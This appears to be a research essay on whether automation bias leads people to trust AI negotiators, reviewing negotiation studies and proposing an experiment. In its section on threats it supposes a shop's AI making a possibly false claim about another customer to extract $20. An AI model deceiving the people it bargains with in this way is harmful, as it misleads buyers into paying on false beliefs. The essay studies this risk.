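Automation-bias research should apply better to AI advisers and delegates, since they are on the user's side. Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) tested both in *Choose Your Agent*, with 243 people who bargained in groups of three. Players took turns proposing trades of coloured chips that were worth different amounts to different players. Each group played three games, with a different kind of AI help in each. An adviser recommended a move, a coach commented on a move the player had drafted, and a delegate made the move for the player, who could not veto it. Players chose on every turn whether to use the help.

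All three ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. In simulations, groups made up only of these agents achieved 59.5% of the largest possible joint gain, compared with 53.7% for groups of people in an earlier study. Zhu and colleagues didn't tell participants that the AI was better.

| | Adviser | Coach | Delegate |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often players used it to make an offer | 55% | 43% | 49% |
| How often players used it to answer an offer | 29% | 27% | 26% |
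| Players who would choose it for another game | 44% | 15% | 19% |

Players often chose not to use the AI, and 21% said they would choose none of the three AI options for another game. Those who consulted the coach about accepting or refusing an offer kept their original decision 96% of the time. The adviser had more influence, as players who asked it for an offer sent its suggestion unchanged 71% of the time. Those who edited a suggestion made the trade smaller more often than they made it larger.

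That 71% could reflect sensible reliance or automation bias. To tell them apart, the researchers would have had to plant some bad suggestions, as Skitka and colleagues did with the automated aid in their simulator. The low overall use is easier to reconcile with earlier research, because people monitor automation better when nothing else competes for their attention, and these players had only the negotiation to think about. Players also had 60 seconds to make a proposal and had to wait more than ten seconds for the AI, which gave them a reason to act alone.

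Groups with access to a delegate achieved 8.4 percentage points more of the largest possible gain than groups without AI, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once Zhu and colleagues corrected for comparing three kinds of help. They attribute the delegate's apparent advantage to a "human filter", in which players with an adviser or coach ignored good suggestions or made them more cautious.

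Players' filtering of the adviser's suggestions can explain only part of the difference between delegate and adviser games. Players used the adviser for 55% of offers and left 71% of its suggestions unchanged, so about 39% of offers in those games came straight from the AI. The share wasn't much higher in delegate games, at 49%. The larger difference was in the offers players wrote without help, which, when accepted, created more joint value in delegate games than in adviser games (3.11 against 2.68). Zhu and colleagues suggest that the delegates' proposals improved trading for everyone, but acknowledge that better bargainers may have chosen to play without the delegate.

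Players couldn't veto the delegate's moves, so the experiment couldn't test whether they would have missed a bad one. AI agents can negotiate badly. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes a buyer's agent overspending its budget, and reports that weaker selling agents earned up to 14% less profit than sellers did when both agents were equally capable.

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between language models acting as buyers and sellers in a supply chain. The models reached agreement 98.9% of the time, but some contracts could lose money. How the two sides divided the gains depended heavily on how patient each model was instructed to be. A manager who sees that almost every negotiation ended in agreement could easily conclude that the models negotiated well, although a model that concedes too much will also reach agreement.

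According to MIT CTL's *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations*, some companies have a person approve the AI's deals and others let it negotiate autonomously. Automation-bias research suggests that approval may not be enough to catch bad deals, because the person who signs may stop reading the contracts after seeing many good ones.

### What carries over to promises and threats

An opponent's threat often depends on a factual claim. Suppose the camera shop's AI says, "Another customer wants this camera, so pay the extra $20 or I'll sell it to them." The shop loses little by walking away if that customer exists, but otherwise it loses a sale, and the buyer has good reason to expect a bluff.

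Losing the camera would cost this buyer $100, so paying $20 makes sense if *p* is above 0.2. Suppose the shop will walk away only if the other customer exists. A buyer who thinks there is a 10% chance that this customer exists should refuse. If the buyer accepts the AI's statement without checking and raises the estimate to 60%, they should pay. Automation bias could therefore make a threat work by leading the buyer to believe a false claim about the shop's customers, even if the buyer then responds sensibly to the mistaken *p*.

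Automation bias should also make people less likely to check whether an AI's promises are kept. Suppose a shop's AI promises a $5 credit on each of the next twelve monthly bills. A customer who finds the credit on the first six bills may stop looking, and would lose $30 without noticing if the shop then stopped paying. Those six credits would make the promise more credible, but also make the breach harder to detect. A buyer is less likely to miss the absence of a single $15 refund, because they are waiting for it.

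Automation research also suggests holding people accountable, which reduced students' errors in the simulator. A purchasing manager who has to show where a market price came from has a similar reason to look it up. However, none of these negotiation studies varied accountability. Zhu and colleagues point out that it may be unclear whether the user, the developer or the system itself is to blame for a delegate's bad deal. A manager who can blame the software may not check the price, even if formally accountable for it.

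Deference doesn't carry over to demands in the same way. People offered less to GPT-5.4 and to players labelled AI, and conceded more to a chatbot they trusted less. When people do give in to a program, other explanations fit at least as well, and these don't involve mistaking its demand for good advice. People may expect the program never to concede, as with the stubborn computer players in bargaining experiments, or they may feel less need to punish it.

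Customers may find it harder to separate an AI's roles as adviser and opponent in a real shop than in a laboratory. A seller's chatbot often introduces itself as an assistant, answers questions about the product and then negotiates the price in the same window. A customer who has just accepted its advice about lenses may keep treating it as an adviser when it says that $210 is a good price. If automation bias affects bargaining with an opponent, it is probably strongest in such cases, and reminding customers that the AI works for the shop might help more than warning them that it can be wrong.

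### An experiment to separate claims from demands

Researchers could test this with a simulated camera sale in which participants keep any money they save. The buyer would receive a message that another customer is waiting, and the seller would then ask for an extra $20. The message would be true half the time, and the buyer could pay a few cents to check it. It would come from the seller for some participants and from an adviser paid to help the buyer for others. In both cases, the sender would be either an AI or a person using the same script. Participants would estimate *p* before deciding whether to pay, and earn a bonus for accuracy.

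If automation bias extends to opponents, buyers should check an AI seller's claims less often than a human seller's, and believe false ones more often. Requiring a random half of the buyers to justify their decisions afterwards would show whether accountability makes them check.

A second part would remove the claim, and the researchers would instead tell every buyer that the seller carries out its threat 30% of the time, whether it is a person or an AI. With *p* fixed, any remaining difference in how often buyers pay would have to come from something else, such as deference to the demand, resentment or a dislike of dealing with machines. In some games the true rate would be 10%, which makes paying a mistake, to test whether buyers give in to an AI when they shouldn't.

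The experiment would need about 390 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60% in the share of buyers who skip the check. It would need about 3,100 people across four groups to have the same chance of detecting an AI-label effect that is ten points larger for advisers than for sellers.
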